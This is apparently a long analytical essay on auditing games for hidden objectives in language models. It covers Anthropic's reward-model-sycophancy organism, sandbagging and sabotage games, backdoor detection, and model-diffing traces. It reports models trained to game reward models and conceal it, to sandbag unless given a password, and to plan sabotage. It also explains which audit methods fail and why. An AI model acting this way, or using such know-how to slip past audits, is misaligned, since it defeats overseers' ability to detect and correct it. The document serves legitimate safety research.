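The analysts found overfitting to the training set. Perspecta-PurdueRutgers's first submission did badly, and its next three did very well on the training networks but badly on both hidden sets. Its fifth did worse on the training networks but better on the hidden ones, well enough to beat the round's target. Similarly, the scores of SRI's main team on the hidden networks rose gradually over its early submissions, and its last submission scored higher still on those networks but lower on the training set.

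None of the teams did significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set, so the analysts concluded that the detectors weren't overfitting to information extracted from the test server. This is evidence against large-scale probing of the server, but it can't rule out a small amount. In round 1, the best detector's cross-entropy on 100 holdout networks was 0.225, and TrojAI gave the 95% confidence interval as 0.098. If that figure is the usual plus-or-minus margin and the losses in round 4 varied about as much, the margin would be 0.058 for a set of 288 networks and 0.082 for the difference between two such sets.

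A team whose loss was close to the target of 0.3465 would have needed to learn about 70 of the 288 test labels to gain that much. Noise could have hidden smaller gains. Running more submissions on the same networks wouldn't necessarily reduce the uncertainty, because one set may contain more of the difficult networks.

The comparison also can't detect a clue left by the production process, because all three sets came from the same process and such a clue would have helped a detector equally on each.

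## Blind auditing games: finding the hidden objective in the training documents

Most clues in trojan contests are numbers that an auditor has to interpret, but in the auditing game that Anthropic published in March 2025, the training data described the answer in plain English. Three of the four teams worked out what was wrong with the model, and their breakthrough was finding a small set of synthetic documents about the behaviour. This is less clearly a shortcut than using a stored batch count would be, because a developer auditing its own model can also search the training data.

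### A model that tries to please its graders

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A second network, the reward model, scores the chatbot's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model learns to imitate human judgement, but it makes mistakes. A chatbot that had learned about those mistakes could exploit them to get high scores. Anthropic planted an objective in Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit such mistakes, and called it reward-model sycophancy.

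The red team first invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. One was giving recipes a higher score for including chocolate, whatever the dish. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* mentions another, a preference for Python code whose variable names follow a style that Python programmers normally avoid. The team then generated many synthetic documents about these errors, written to look like blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts, and trained the model on them.

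Reading about the errors did not make the model exploit them, so in a second stage the red team trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and held out the other 5 as a test. The finished model exploited the held-out errors too. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that, according to the documents, reward models give them high scores. Anthropic therefore concluded that the model had a general objective of getting high scores from reward models, and not just 47 separate habits.

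This test depends on the training documents, because the model had no other way to learn about the held-out errors. These documents give away the answer, but they are also the organisers' main evidence that it is correct.

At first the model readily admitted that it wanted high scores. The red team trained it to hide this, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that this penalty is one of the invented errors. The documents therefore contained both the objective and the reason for concealing it.

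### What the four teams did

VentureBeat reports that three teams had the model's weights and a representative sample of its training data, while the fourth could only query the model through an API. According to a reader's notes on Anthropic's paper, two of the three could also use sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features. The third team could not use them and searched the data instead. Sam Marks, one of the lead researchers, told VentureBeat that such audits take human teams a few days.

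After each auditing team had done an open-ended investigation, the red team told it about one of the 52 behaviours. The auditors had to explain the behaviour's root cause and list any other bad behaviours with the same cause. To win, they had to attribute the behaviours to errors in reward models and identify all 52.

The full list was in the documents, so this rule favoured any team that found them. An auditor who only talked to the model would have had to find dozens of unrelated habits by chance. Nine of the errors in the replication's list apply only to responses in a particular language, so an auditor who wrote only in English would probably have missed them.

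The teams did get some leads from conversation. They collected many odd responses, and when they asked the model to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the opening of some of its answers, using text that looked like a private scratchpad and a reminder of what not to mention. The model sometimes continued by writing that it should avoid mentioning reward models.

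Once a team had found the documents, it could read the list of errors or ask the model to list all the reward-model biases it had learned about. The model had learned to conceal its objective, but it would still describe these biases to anyone who knew to ask about them.

The fourth team failed, and Anthropic concluded that access to the training data had been crucial. That is plausible, but the fourth team also lacked the weights, so we can't tell which mattered. The result is also weak evidence that access mattered at all. If it made no difference and one of four equally good teams was bound to fail, the team with the least access would still have a 25% chance of being the one that failed. A better test would include some teams with the data but not the weights, and others with the reverse.

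### Two ways to find the same documents

The best team needed only one researcher and 90 minutes to find the documents. It gave the model inputs such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that became active. One feature responded to text about reward-model errors.

Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, which in this case were passages from the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues point out in their replication that the autoencoder had also been trained on the synthetic documents. The team's success therefore depended on the documents both to learn the features and to interpret them.

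The Anthropic researchers were astonished at first, because the team seemed to have extracted undisclosed knowledge from the model. They then realized that a tool that matched texts by subject might have found the revealing documents without examining the model, since both those documents and the team's input discussed AI systems behaving in unintended ways.

They tested this with semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. Typically, such a search represents every text as a list of numbers and compares the query *q* with each document *d* by calculating

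similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. Semantic search with the team's own input as the query found the documents about reward-model errors just as well.

Similarity search does worse when the auditor starts from the model's behaviour. Suppose each text is represented by two numbers, the first for how much it concerns AI behaviour and the second for how much it concerns cooking. A document about the chocolate error might be (0.9, 0.3) and an ordinary recipe (0, 1). A query about worrying AI behaviour, (1, 0), has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the document and 0 with the recipe. But if the auditor searches with the model's strange chocolate omelette recipe, (0, 1), the document scores 0.32 and ranks below every ordinary recipe in the data, each of which scores 1.

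Anthropic found the same thing in practice. A search using the omelette recipe returned only other recipes. But when researchers looked at the features active while the model wrote the recipe, they found some about reward-model errors among those about cooking. By switching these features on and off, they showed that the features caused the model to add chocolate.

This is the best evidence from the exercise that looking inside the model can do more than searching its data. The researchers started from a behaviour and tested its cause, so they didn't rely on a lucky choice of search terms. But the features may have been easy to recognise because the model had read so much about reward-model errors. A model that learned the same habits from faulty ratings alone might not have a feature with such an obvious meaning.

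### How the documents help auditors who never read them

In a forum discussion of the results, Marks wrote that the documents were plausibly important for all the auditing techniques, including those that used only the model's outputs. Training had exposed the model to many explicit statements about language models exploiting reward-model errors, so it may have been able to explain the real reason for its chocolate recipes, even when it did not do so. A model that learned the same behaviour only through rewards might have no such explanation to give.

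The clearest sign is that the model revealed information about the reward-model errors in 2.4% of the samples it wrote without a prompt. The red team had added a tag to the start of each document to prevent this. Marks called the leak purely an artifact of the training and expected the rate to be close to zero if the same documents had been mixed into the model's original training data.

The same artifact may also have helped techniques that ask the model to play a different role. In user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's, so it may not apply its training to keep secrets. In third-person sampling, it continues a passage that describes the assistant's odd behaviour and is about to explain the cause. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in Anthropic's study, user persona sampling revealed information about the errors in 1.2% of samples and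 third-person sampling did so in 11.4%.

At those rates, an auditor would need about 250 samples of user messages, 25 third-person passages, or 125 samples with no prompt to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one revealing answer. If the three rates are comparable, getting the model to speak as the user was less effective than giving it no prompt. The user-message version's occasional successes may owe more to the documents than to any difference between the model's two roles. Marks called that version only marginally effective. The third-person version clearly did better than an empty prompt, but its prompt also specified what kind of explanation to write.

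Later models fit this account. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some *AuditBench* models on documents and others on example conversations. Before any training against confession, the models trained on documents admitted their planted behaviours in about 51% of responses to test prompts, compared with about 9% for those trained on conversations. The next section compares planting methods more carefully.

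Still, models can sometimes describe a planted behaviour without having read about it. For a January 2026 game described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained one model only on examples of sabotage, after removing the instructions and private reasoning that had produced them. When they prompted it with "The next time I'm deployed", it continued with a plan to sabotage Anthropic by inserting vulnerabilities. They suggest that the model may have learned the goal from subtle patterns in the examples.

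### Is searching the data a shortcut?

Searching the training documents is arguably a shortcut, because they discuss the hidden objective openly and the data of a naturally misaligned model might not. A chatbot could learn to exploit a flawed reward model from thousands of scores without explanations, and a search for texts about AI misbehaviour would then find nothing that explained the problem. Anthropic accepts this point and says that real audits can't count on a small part of the data fully explaining what is wrong.

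However, developers have their training data, and it would be negligent not to search it. The game represented an audit inside the company that trained the model, where the data is a legitimate source of information. Some real problems would also leave evidence in the data. For instance, an attacker might add poisoned texts, or human raters might consistently reward flattery.

The documents described how language models in general exploit reward models, and the audited model didn't start to do so until the second stage of training. So an auditor who found them still had to connect them to the model's strange behaviour. The game made this easy by revealing one of the 52 behaviours, which a team could look up.

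These arguments partly address different questions. Searching the data was a fair way to play the game, but the same search might not work on a model whose developers hadn't written documents about its objective. The documents are a clue that comes from how this model was made, since someone could plant a similar tendency without them. The three successful teams showed that auditors can find an explanation when the data contains one, but it is unknown whether they could have worked out the objective without that explanation.

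The search would probably also be harder in a full training set. Ordinary web text includes many research papers, news stories and novels about AI systems that misbehave, and a query about worrying AI behaviour would return those too. An auditor would need to work out which documents had affected the model, and tracing a particular behaviour back to its cause could be most useful for this.

Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from how the teams compared, since there were only four. Marks was more confident, telling VentureBeat that the company could probably catch hidden objectives "in all the cases where this happens", though perhaps not in future models. A single model whose training data described its objective is weak evidence for that claim.

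### AI agents play the same game

Human auditors can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start from scratch as often as researchers want. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic gave the same model to an agent that could chat with it, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools.

A single agent won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent runs, each with a 13% chance of success, would produce at least one success about 43% of the time, so much of the improvement could have come from more attempts, although the system still had to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

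The researchers found that semantic search and interpretability tools were key to winning. This matches what the human teams found, and it comes from repeated runs rather than four attempts. But both tools can lead to the synthetic documents, so the agents' success has the same limitation as the teams'. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agent. They took steps to avoid overfitting, but warn that the results may be unrepresentative.

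Another of their agents used only conversation, running hundreds of exchanges in parallel. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours in a different set of models, so auditors don't always need the training data. Its job was easier in one respect, because it only had to collect many suspicious transcripts for a person to review and didn't have to explain why a model behaved as it did.

### A public copy of the model

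In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a version of the model based on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They trained it on the same synthetic documents that Anthropic had used, and released all the training data, including those documents. Anyone can therefore repeat the audit with and without the documents to see how much harder it is without them.

In the second stage of training, the researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead of reinforcement learning. DPO trains a model on pairs of responses and makes the better one in each pair more likely. They scored each response by counting how many of the invented errors it exploited. For each prompt, they paired the two highest-scoring responses with the two lowest-scoring ones. The resulting model also exploited held-out errors, and a final round of training taught it not to reveal why.

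The evidence that the Llama version has a general objective is weaker than for the original. The researchers tested this by giving each model news articles, one of which described a new preference and attributed it to reward models or to someone else, such as a mathematician. During training, the original became more inclined to follow preferences attributed to reward models, and the gap between these and other preferences grew by 11 percentage points. The Llama version showed only a small increase, within the margin of error. It may have learned the list of errors more thoroughly than the aim of pleasing reward models.

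Both role-playing techniques, sampling the user's message and continuing a third-person passage, worked on the Llama version before the final round of training. That training reduced their success rates to almost zero, although it had not included either technique. Training a model on documents that describe a planted behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will reveal it. Whether these techniques worked on the original model depended on both its training documents and how well it had learned to conceal the behaviour.

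Sheshadri and colleagues also looked for the objective with a sparse autoencoder that had never been trained on the synthetic documents. They examined the 20 features most active at the start of the assistant's turn and found one that activated when the model exploited an error. For example, it activated on unnecessary decimal places, irrelevant film recommendations and reminders to vote. It also activated on the synthetic documents.

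This removes one advantage the original teams had, but the researchers already knew what they were looking for. In the ordinary Llama model, the feature mostly responds to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor without the documents could easily have overlooked it. The researchers say they aren't sure it would have helped an auditing team.

Other researchers have begun to use the released material. *When are concealment features learned* compares the model at three stages of training to find when features linked to concealment appear. In an earlier analysis, the same researcher used 3,573 pairs of responses, each with one that concealed the objective and one that confessed it, and found 43 features that were consistently more active during concealment.

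Publishing the documents creates a new risk of leakage, because AI auditors trained after December 2025 may have been trained on them. An agent that recognises the chocolate recipes from its training data could name the objective without investigating anything. The names of the public models are a more direct clue. The auditing-agents account on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, includes models whose names end in phrases such as "emotional_bond" and "animal_welfare", which identify the planted behaviour. The names also indicate whether each model was trained on transcripts or documents. Researchers who use these models in a blind test need to rename them first.

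### Games without the training data

No published game has given the same auditors the same model with and without its training data. But several later games did not rely on searching the training data, and their results were mixed.

The UK AI Security Institute ran one of these games with FAR.AI, a research organisation, and Anthropic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes how the blue team had to work out which of five models were sandbagging, meaning deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities. Two sandbagged unless the input contained a password. The other three were harmless, but two of these had strange habits, such as overusing double negatives, meant to raise false suspicions. The blue team couldn't see any of the training data.

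In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes to look for signs of deception. It classified only one model correctly. It was more than 90% sure that each of the harmless models was sandbagging, and said it would deploy only Cedar, which was a sandbagger. Cedar had learned to imitate the answers of a weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine.

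In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Cedar's scores rose sharply after it was trained on a single correct answer, and the team raised its estimate that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team still got only two of the five models right, because it dropped its correct suspicion of the other sandbagger. Five models are too few to show that the team did worse than chance, since someone tossing a coin for each model would get one or none right 19% of the time.

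One of the harmless models, Yew, was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team had the original Llama model as a trusted reference, and comparing the two sets of weights would probably have revealed the match. The rules prohibited trying to identify which model each test model was built from. This blocked an easy way to get the correct answer that had nothing to do with detecting sandbagging. The team ended up 95% sure that Yew was sandbagging.

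The auditor in Treutlein and colleagues' game did much better. He had to tell three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work from two that weren't. He worked from an automated agent's reports and the roughly 2,100 test transcripts it had produced from about 700 sets of instructions, and he identified all five models correctly within two hours. The task was easier than finding a hidden objective, though, because the sabotage models had not been trained to avoid detection, and some openly wrote out their plans in their reasoning.

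One of the saboteurs had been trained on documents describing its sabotage. But one of the harmless models had been trained on documents about the principles that Claude is meant to follow, so signs of document training would not have been enough to identify a saboteur. All five models also came from the same version of Claude, which had additional training on Anthropic's internal knowledge.

That shared starting point mattered because both harmless models misbehaved more often than the public version of Claude. If the researchers had used models as well behaved as the public version for comparison, the average misbehaviour scores alone would have exposed every saboteur, but much of the difference would have been a side effect of the extra training. With the more closely matched models, only the most blatant saboteur had clearly higher scores, and the auditor had to find the other two by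 reading individual transcripts.

In the larger *AuditBench* experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues tested their agent with 13 sets of tools, none of which searched the training data. Using only ordinary conversation, the agent identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, the raw-text method described earlier, it did so in 58.0%, and most of the gain came from models trained on documents.

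Models trained on example conversations can also reveal something about their training. One planted behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only enthusiastic praise and treat everyone else normally. An auditing agent would usually miss this unless it happened to claim to work at Anthropic. But when Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent a tool that made the model write user messages, some of them began by saying the writer was an Anthropic researcher. The agent sent these messages back to the model, saw the exaggerated praise, and worked out the pattern.

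The researchers say the model produced these messages because its training conversations included users from Anthropic. This explanation is incomplete, because at the stage that planted the behaviour, they trained the model to predict only the assistant's side of each conversation. The users' messages were part of its input, but it was not trained to write them. The model may have associated its unusual behaviour with Anthropic researchers strongly enough to mention them unprompted. The messages would then be partly a clue to the behaviour and not just recalled training data.

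## Controlled experiments: traces of narrow fine-tuning in language models

An auditor who can't see a model's training data may still be able to infer its subject. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that a language model fine-tuned on a single subject shows signs of that subject in its activations even when it reads about something else. They detected these signs by comparing the model with the version from before fine-tuning, much as TrojAI's weight-based detectors subtracted a public reference model. Researchers make most model organisms by narrow fine-tuning, so an auditing tool that does well on them may have detected the planted behaviour or only recent training on one subject.

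### Subtracting one model's activations from the other's

The researchers give both models the same 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. For each of the first five tokens in a passage, they record the activations in the middle layer of each model and subtract one set from the other. They then average the differences over all the passages:

δ̄ⱼ = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [*f*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ) − *b*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ)]

Here *f*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ) and *b*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ) are the activations of the fine-tuned and original models at position *j* of passage *x*ᵢ, and *N* is 10,000.

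Averaging removes most of what is particular to each passage. Suppose fine-tuning raises one activation by 0.1 on average, but the change varies randomly between passages with a standard deviation of 1. In a single passage, the random variation hides the shift. Averaging over 10,000 passages reduces the standard deviation to 0.01, a tenth of the size of the shift.

The result is a list of numbers with no obvious meaning, which the researchers interpret with three tools. Logit Lens treats the list as if it came from the end of the network. A language model's last step multiplies its final activations by a matrix *W*, which has one row per token, to give every token a score. Logit Lens applies this step directly to the difference from the middle layer:

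*p* = softmax(*W* · norm(δ̄))

The norm function is the rescaling the model normally applies to its final activations, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The tokens with the highest probabilities are the ones the difference promotes most. Logit Lens skips the layers between the one being read and the output, so it can give misleading results.

In Patchscope, the researchers give the fine-tuned model a prompt that repeats a few words, roughly "man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. They replace the middle-layer activations at the question mark with a scaled copy of the mean difference. The model tends to continue the pattern with the word that those activations most resemble. The choice of example words affects the result, so the researchers use three sets and keep only the tokens that rank highly with all of them.

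The researchers also steer the model by adding a scaled copy of the difference to its activations at every token while it writes, using the largest scale at which the text still makes sense. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the top Patchscope tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, this model wrote about tripling the risk and buying high-growth stocks.

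### Guessing what 33 models had learned

Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 model organisms, made from seven public models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had trained on synthetic documents containing false claims, such as that cakes should bake at 450 degrees. Six had trained on bad medical, sporting or financial advice, which can make a model misbehave more widely. Another six had trained to hide a secret word in a guessing game. The last had acquired a preference for cats from a dataset of number sequences alone.

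An AI agent based on GPT-5 then tried to guess why each model had been fine-tuned. It received the tokens from Logit Lens and Patchscope, plus steered and unsteered answers to 20 prompts. One version could also send five prompts of its own to both models. Comparison agents saw only ordinary answers to the 20 prompts but could send up to 50 more prompts. A grader model scored the guesses from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly the right subject and 4 or more required specific details.

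| Agent | Own prompts | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The 1% can't be a share of 33 models, since one model would be 3%. The paper's claim that its agent was over 30 times better at identifying details depends on this figure, so that claim deserves some caution. The advantage in identifying the subject is much clearer. The gap was even wider, 97% against 12%, in a single run with a weaker agent that didn't reason before answering, so the agent's own skill can't explain much of the success.

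For the document-trained models, though, an agent could get a grade of 2 just by naming the subject. The answer "baking advice" passed for the cake model, even if the agent hadn't noticed that what the model had learned about baking was false. Fine-tuning on accurate baking documents would probably have produced the same cooking words, and none of the 33 models is a control of this kind.

The cat model's training data didn't mention cats, yet Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the agent identified the preference without sending any prompts. Those words can't have come from the subject of the data, so in this case the trace must reflect something the model had learned, though there was only one model of this kind.

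An auditor may not have the chat model as it was before fine-tuning, only the base model from before its developer trained it to chat. The researchers repeated the test using the base model for comparison, with five false beliefs in each of two models. The difference between the base and fine-tuned models included the effects of all the chat training as well as the planted belief. The trace was weaker, but the agents' grades were not significantly different.

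Chat training alone left no clear trace in the three models tested. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test checks for tokens related to a subject, and general chat training has no single subject. In three models specialised in medical, food or satellite images, the trace had almost disappeared, but an agent that relied on it without prompting the model still did better than the chat-only agent with 50 prompts. Allowing the first agent five prompts removed most of that advantage. This agent couldn't send images, so it tended to describe them in words and lose track of what it had already worked out.

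### Why training on one subject leaves a trace

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can reduce its training loss by making cake-related words slightly more likely everywhere. The data contains no other texts on which this would increase the loss.

To test this, they ran both models on the same text. In the fine-tuned model, they replaced the part of each activation that lies along the mean difference with the corresponding part from the original model. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the mean difference is nonzero only in the first. If the fine-tuned model has (3, 2) and the original has (1, 5), the replacement gives (1, 2).

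Replacing the trace increased the loss on the synthetic documents in all three models tested, so the trace had been helping the models predict them. On ordinary web text, the replacement reduced the loss for Qwen and Llama, so the trace had been making their predictions worse, as would be expected from overfitting. Gemma's loss on web text rose slightly, but replacing unrelated parts of its activations raised it by about as much, so this result was inconclusive.

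### Mixing in unrelated text

If the cause is a lack of variety, adding unrelated text to the training data should weaken the trace. The researchers mixed 40,000 synthetic documents about a false claim with 4,000 to 80,000 web texts, in ratios from 1:0.1 to 1:2. Even the smallest addition reduced the trace substantially. At 1:1, no agent had an average grade above 2, and at 1:2 the steered text was almost no closer to the training documents than ordinary answers. But in Qwen, the relevant tokens never disappeared completely.

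Such a small addition of web text made a surprisingly large difference. A likely explanation is that a few thousand ordinary texts are enough for the model to learn when it is reading a document about cake and when it isn't. Dilution alone would hardly weaken the trace. Suppose "cake" makes up 1% of the words in the documents and 0.01% of ordinary text. If the model could learn only one fixed frequency for the word, adding a tenth as much web text would lower the best frequency from 1% to about 0.91%.

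To see whether the planted beliefs survived, the researchers averaged scores from three tests: multiple-choice questions, open questions, and a comparison of a true account with a false one. In Llama, the trace fell to the baseline at a ratio of 1:0.1, but the false beliefs also weakened. They weakened much less in Qwen and Gemma. Training on fewer documents also weakened both the trace and the belief.

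Mixing ordinary conversations into the harmful-advice data weakened the trace, but the agent using the trace still beat the chat-only agent with 50 prompts. The models continued to misbehave, and how often they did depended far more on the subject of the advice than on the mixing.

If a behaviour persists while its trace fades, most of the trace was not a necessary effect of the behaviour. The trace is therefore largely evidence of how the models were trained, at least for Qwen, Gemma and the harmful-advice models. In Llama, some of the fading may reflect a weaker belief.

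Minder and colleagues conclude that narrowly fine-tuned model organisms are poor stand-ins for models given ordinary post-training, where varied data and many objectives should leave weaker and more scattered traces. However, a real saboteur might also fine-tune narrowly. If the saboteur started from a public model, as in TrojAI's scenario, an auditor could subtract that model from the suspect one, and the trace would be legitimate evidence.

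This is a good reason to use the method on models from public repositories, but it doesn't make the high scores a good measure of auditing skill. Many honest fine-tunes are narrow too. A bank's customer-service model might also produce "stocks" and "investments", so the auditor would still have to find out whether its advice was bad. A saboteur who mixed in ordinary data, perhaps only to keep the model generally useful, would leave a weaker trace. Success on narrow organisms is even weaker evidence that the method would help a developer find an objective that emerged during ordinary post-training.

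### Traces that survive mixing

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, found that mixing hides the trace from some tools more than others. They compare the models' outputs instead of their activations. For each token *v* that could follow a text *x*, they calculate

Δ(*v*, *x*) = *F*(*v*, *x*) − *B*(*v*, *x*)

where *F* and *B* are the scores that the fine-tuned and original models give the token before softmax. They do this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts, list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and count how often each token makes the list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a random token would appear on about 0.1% of the lists.

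On the false-baking model made from the smaller Qwen, this method found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every mixing ratio up to 1:2. An agent that used those tokens also got better grades. The comparison covers only one set of beliefs in one small model, and Minder and colleagues had never seen the tokens disappear completely in that model. Still, a developer who tests mixing with only one tool could wrongly conclude that the trace is gone.

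Kocher and colleagues also examined the public copy of Anthropic's reward-model sycophant. "AI" appeared on 60.6% of the lists, "Kotlin" (a programming language) on 14.9% and "chocolate" on 12.5%. The top tokens matched at least a third of the 52 invented errors, even though the model had been trained in concealment. These tokens would have given an auditor a good idea of what to ask about, but would not have explained the strange behaviour. They could also reflect the training documents as much as the model's habits.

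Some of what the method finds clearly comes from how the training data was produced. In a model trained on false claims about cakes and code comments, one group of tokens consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which matched the headings of the synthetic documents. Documents that planted the same beliefs without such headings would presumably not leave this trace. Mixing web text into the training data can also leave traces. In many cases, adding more web text made pornographic words more likely, perhaps because the web text contained such language or because further training undid the model's earlier tendency to avoid it.

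Broad training can also leave visible traces. When Kocher and colleagues compared a Llama model with a version trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay". These reflect a style of writing, which a search for subject-related tokens could easily miss.

Auditors learn less if they compare only two models' written answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two methods that do this. Both detected the dangerous advice of a model trained on risky finance, but neither noticed that another model assumed its user was female. They reported that this second model gave shorter, less detailed answers and occasionally failed, for example by repeating itself. An auditor could tell from those signs that someone had altered the model, but would learn nothing about the planted behaviour.

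The hidden-word models pose a similar problem, because an auditor may recognise the game without finding the word. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests a tool that describes activation differences in words. To separate recognising the game from finding the word, it uses one list for the secret word and another for general signs of concealment, such as "hint" and "secret". Minder and colleagues' chat-only agents did very well on these models, mainly because the models openly said they were playing a guessing game.

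### Training on documents or on conversations

AuditBench shows how much the planting method affects a complete investigation. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of its 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, combining two kinds of training data with two ways of training the model not to confess. The data were either 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional tests in which the model showed the behaviour, or 3,000 conversations demonstrating it and 3,000 ordinary ones. To prevent confessions, they used either supervised fine-tuning on answers that revealed nothing, or KTO, a method that also used confessions as examples of what not to write.

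The investigating agent made 16 attempts per model with each set of tools. Averaged over the tools, it identified the behaviour in 51.3% of attempts on models trained on documents, with supervised training against confession. On models trained on conversations, with KTO, it succeeded in only 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The tools that examined or altered the model's activations helped only in the easiest condition, which was document-trained models with supervised training against confession. There they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on the corresponding conversation-trained models, and they lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points on both kinds of KTO model.

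The explicit descriptions in the documents may not be the only cause of this gap. Half of the conversation data was unrelated to the behaviour, while the document data, as Sheshadri and colleagues describe it, was all about the behaviour. They also didn't adjust the training so that both kinds of model showed the behaviour equally often, and a model that shows it more often is easier to catch however it was trained.

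### Planting the same behaviour at the same strength

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this last difference. They planted three harmless behaviours in two models with about 1 billion parameters: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the amount of training data and the learning rate so that different versions showed a behaviour about equally often when a prompt called for it. On new prompts, nearly all the versions showed the behaviour at a rate within 6 percentage points of the comparison version's.

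The researchers planted behaviours in seven ways. In six, they fine-tuned a finished chatbot on documents, conversations or pairs of better and worse responses, with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. In the seventh, they repeated a stage of OLMo's original post-training with the behaviour worked into some of the examples, which is closer to how a behaviour might arise by accident. They could do this because OLMo, one of the two models, has public training data. That stage used DPO, the method also used to make the public copy of the reward-model sycophant.

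They also trained "student" models on conversations written by the finished models, the "teachers". Each student came from a different model family than its teacher, because a student from the same family might pick up traits through hidden patterns in the teacher's writing.

One of the four auditing tools was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The table shows how often an investigator using the oracle identified the behaviour when the prompts were unrelated to that behaviour.

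| Models | Behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Models with the behaviour built into post-training | 10.8% |
| All students | 16.3% |
| Students of conversation-trained models | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained models | 21.7% |
| Students of DPO-trained models | 5.6% |

The strength of the behaviour can't explain gaps this large, so much of what the oracles detected must have come from how the researchers planted it. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained models are easier to read partly because their training data has an unnatural style. A student learns from its teacher's ordinary way of answering, so it doesn't pick up that style. Building the behaviour into post-training usually made it hard to read with the other tools too, except with Logit Lens on the Italian-food models.

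The remaining methods ranked differently in how easy they were to read depending on the behaviour, the tool and the model family. Submarine models trained on machine-written data were also generally harder to read than those trained on existing data. Changing the order of the training examples had little effect, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the differences. However, the researchers tested this only on the baking models, which were hard to read anyway.

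In the Italian-food models, oracles that received the activation differences between the fine-tuned and original models did much better with some planting methods than others, while oracles that received only the fine-tuned model's activations did about equally well with all of them. Subtracting the original model's activations may therefore reveal details of how a behaviour was planted that are harder to see in the fine-tuned model alone. Subtracting weights could do the same.

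Szablewski and colleagues also dispute the benefits of mixing. In eight comparisons on OLMo, adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the oracles substantially less accurate in two, made them substantially more accurate in two, and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues had found a clear reduction with a tenth as much unrelated data.

The two studies' results conflict less than they appear to. Minder and colleagues kept the number of documents fixed and let the planted beliefs weaken, while Szablewski and colleagues, whose strongest evidence against mixing comes from activation oracles that the earlier study didn't use, matched how often the behaviour appeared. Both teams used Logit Lens, which tended to reveal less in the mixed models whenever its results rose above the noise. Mixing probably weakens the kind of trace Minder and colleagues measured, but it doesn't reliably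 make a model harder to audit.

The small models and harmless behaviours limit how far these results apply. A 1-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to favour Italian food may not store that preference in the way a larger model stores a plan to deceive its developers.

### Controls that have also seen the trigger

None of these comparisons tests whether a tool can distinguish a planted behaviour from clean training on the same prompts. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) ran that test for backdoors in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They planted five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and, for each, trained a matched control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. They say they know of no earlier work that used such controls to evaluate methods for comparing two models. TrojAI's organisers had similarly put ineffective triggers into the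 data of some clean models.

The researchers compared weights, activations and outputs on the same models, and scored each method by how high it ranked a word related to the hidden behaviour. Their best method, which used the weights, ranked such a word in its top ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. Comparing output probabilities worked just as well on backdoors planted in the usual way, but the researchers showed that backdoors don't have to leave a clear trace on ordinary text.

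The controls revealed two false successes. One method picked out words associated with refusal when tested on a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. This looked like a detection when the researchers compared the model only with its original, but not when they also used the control.

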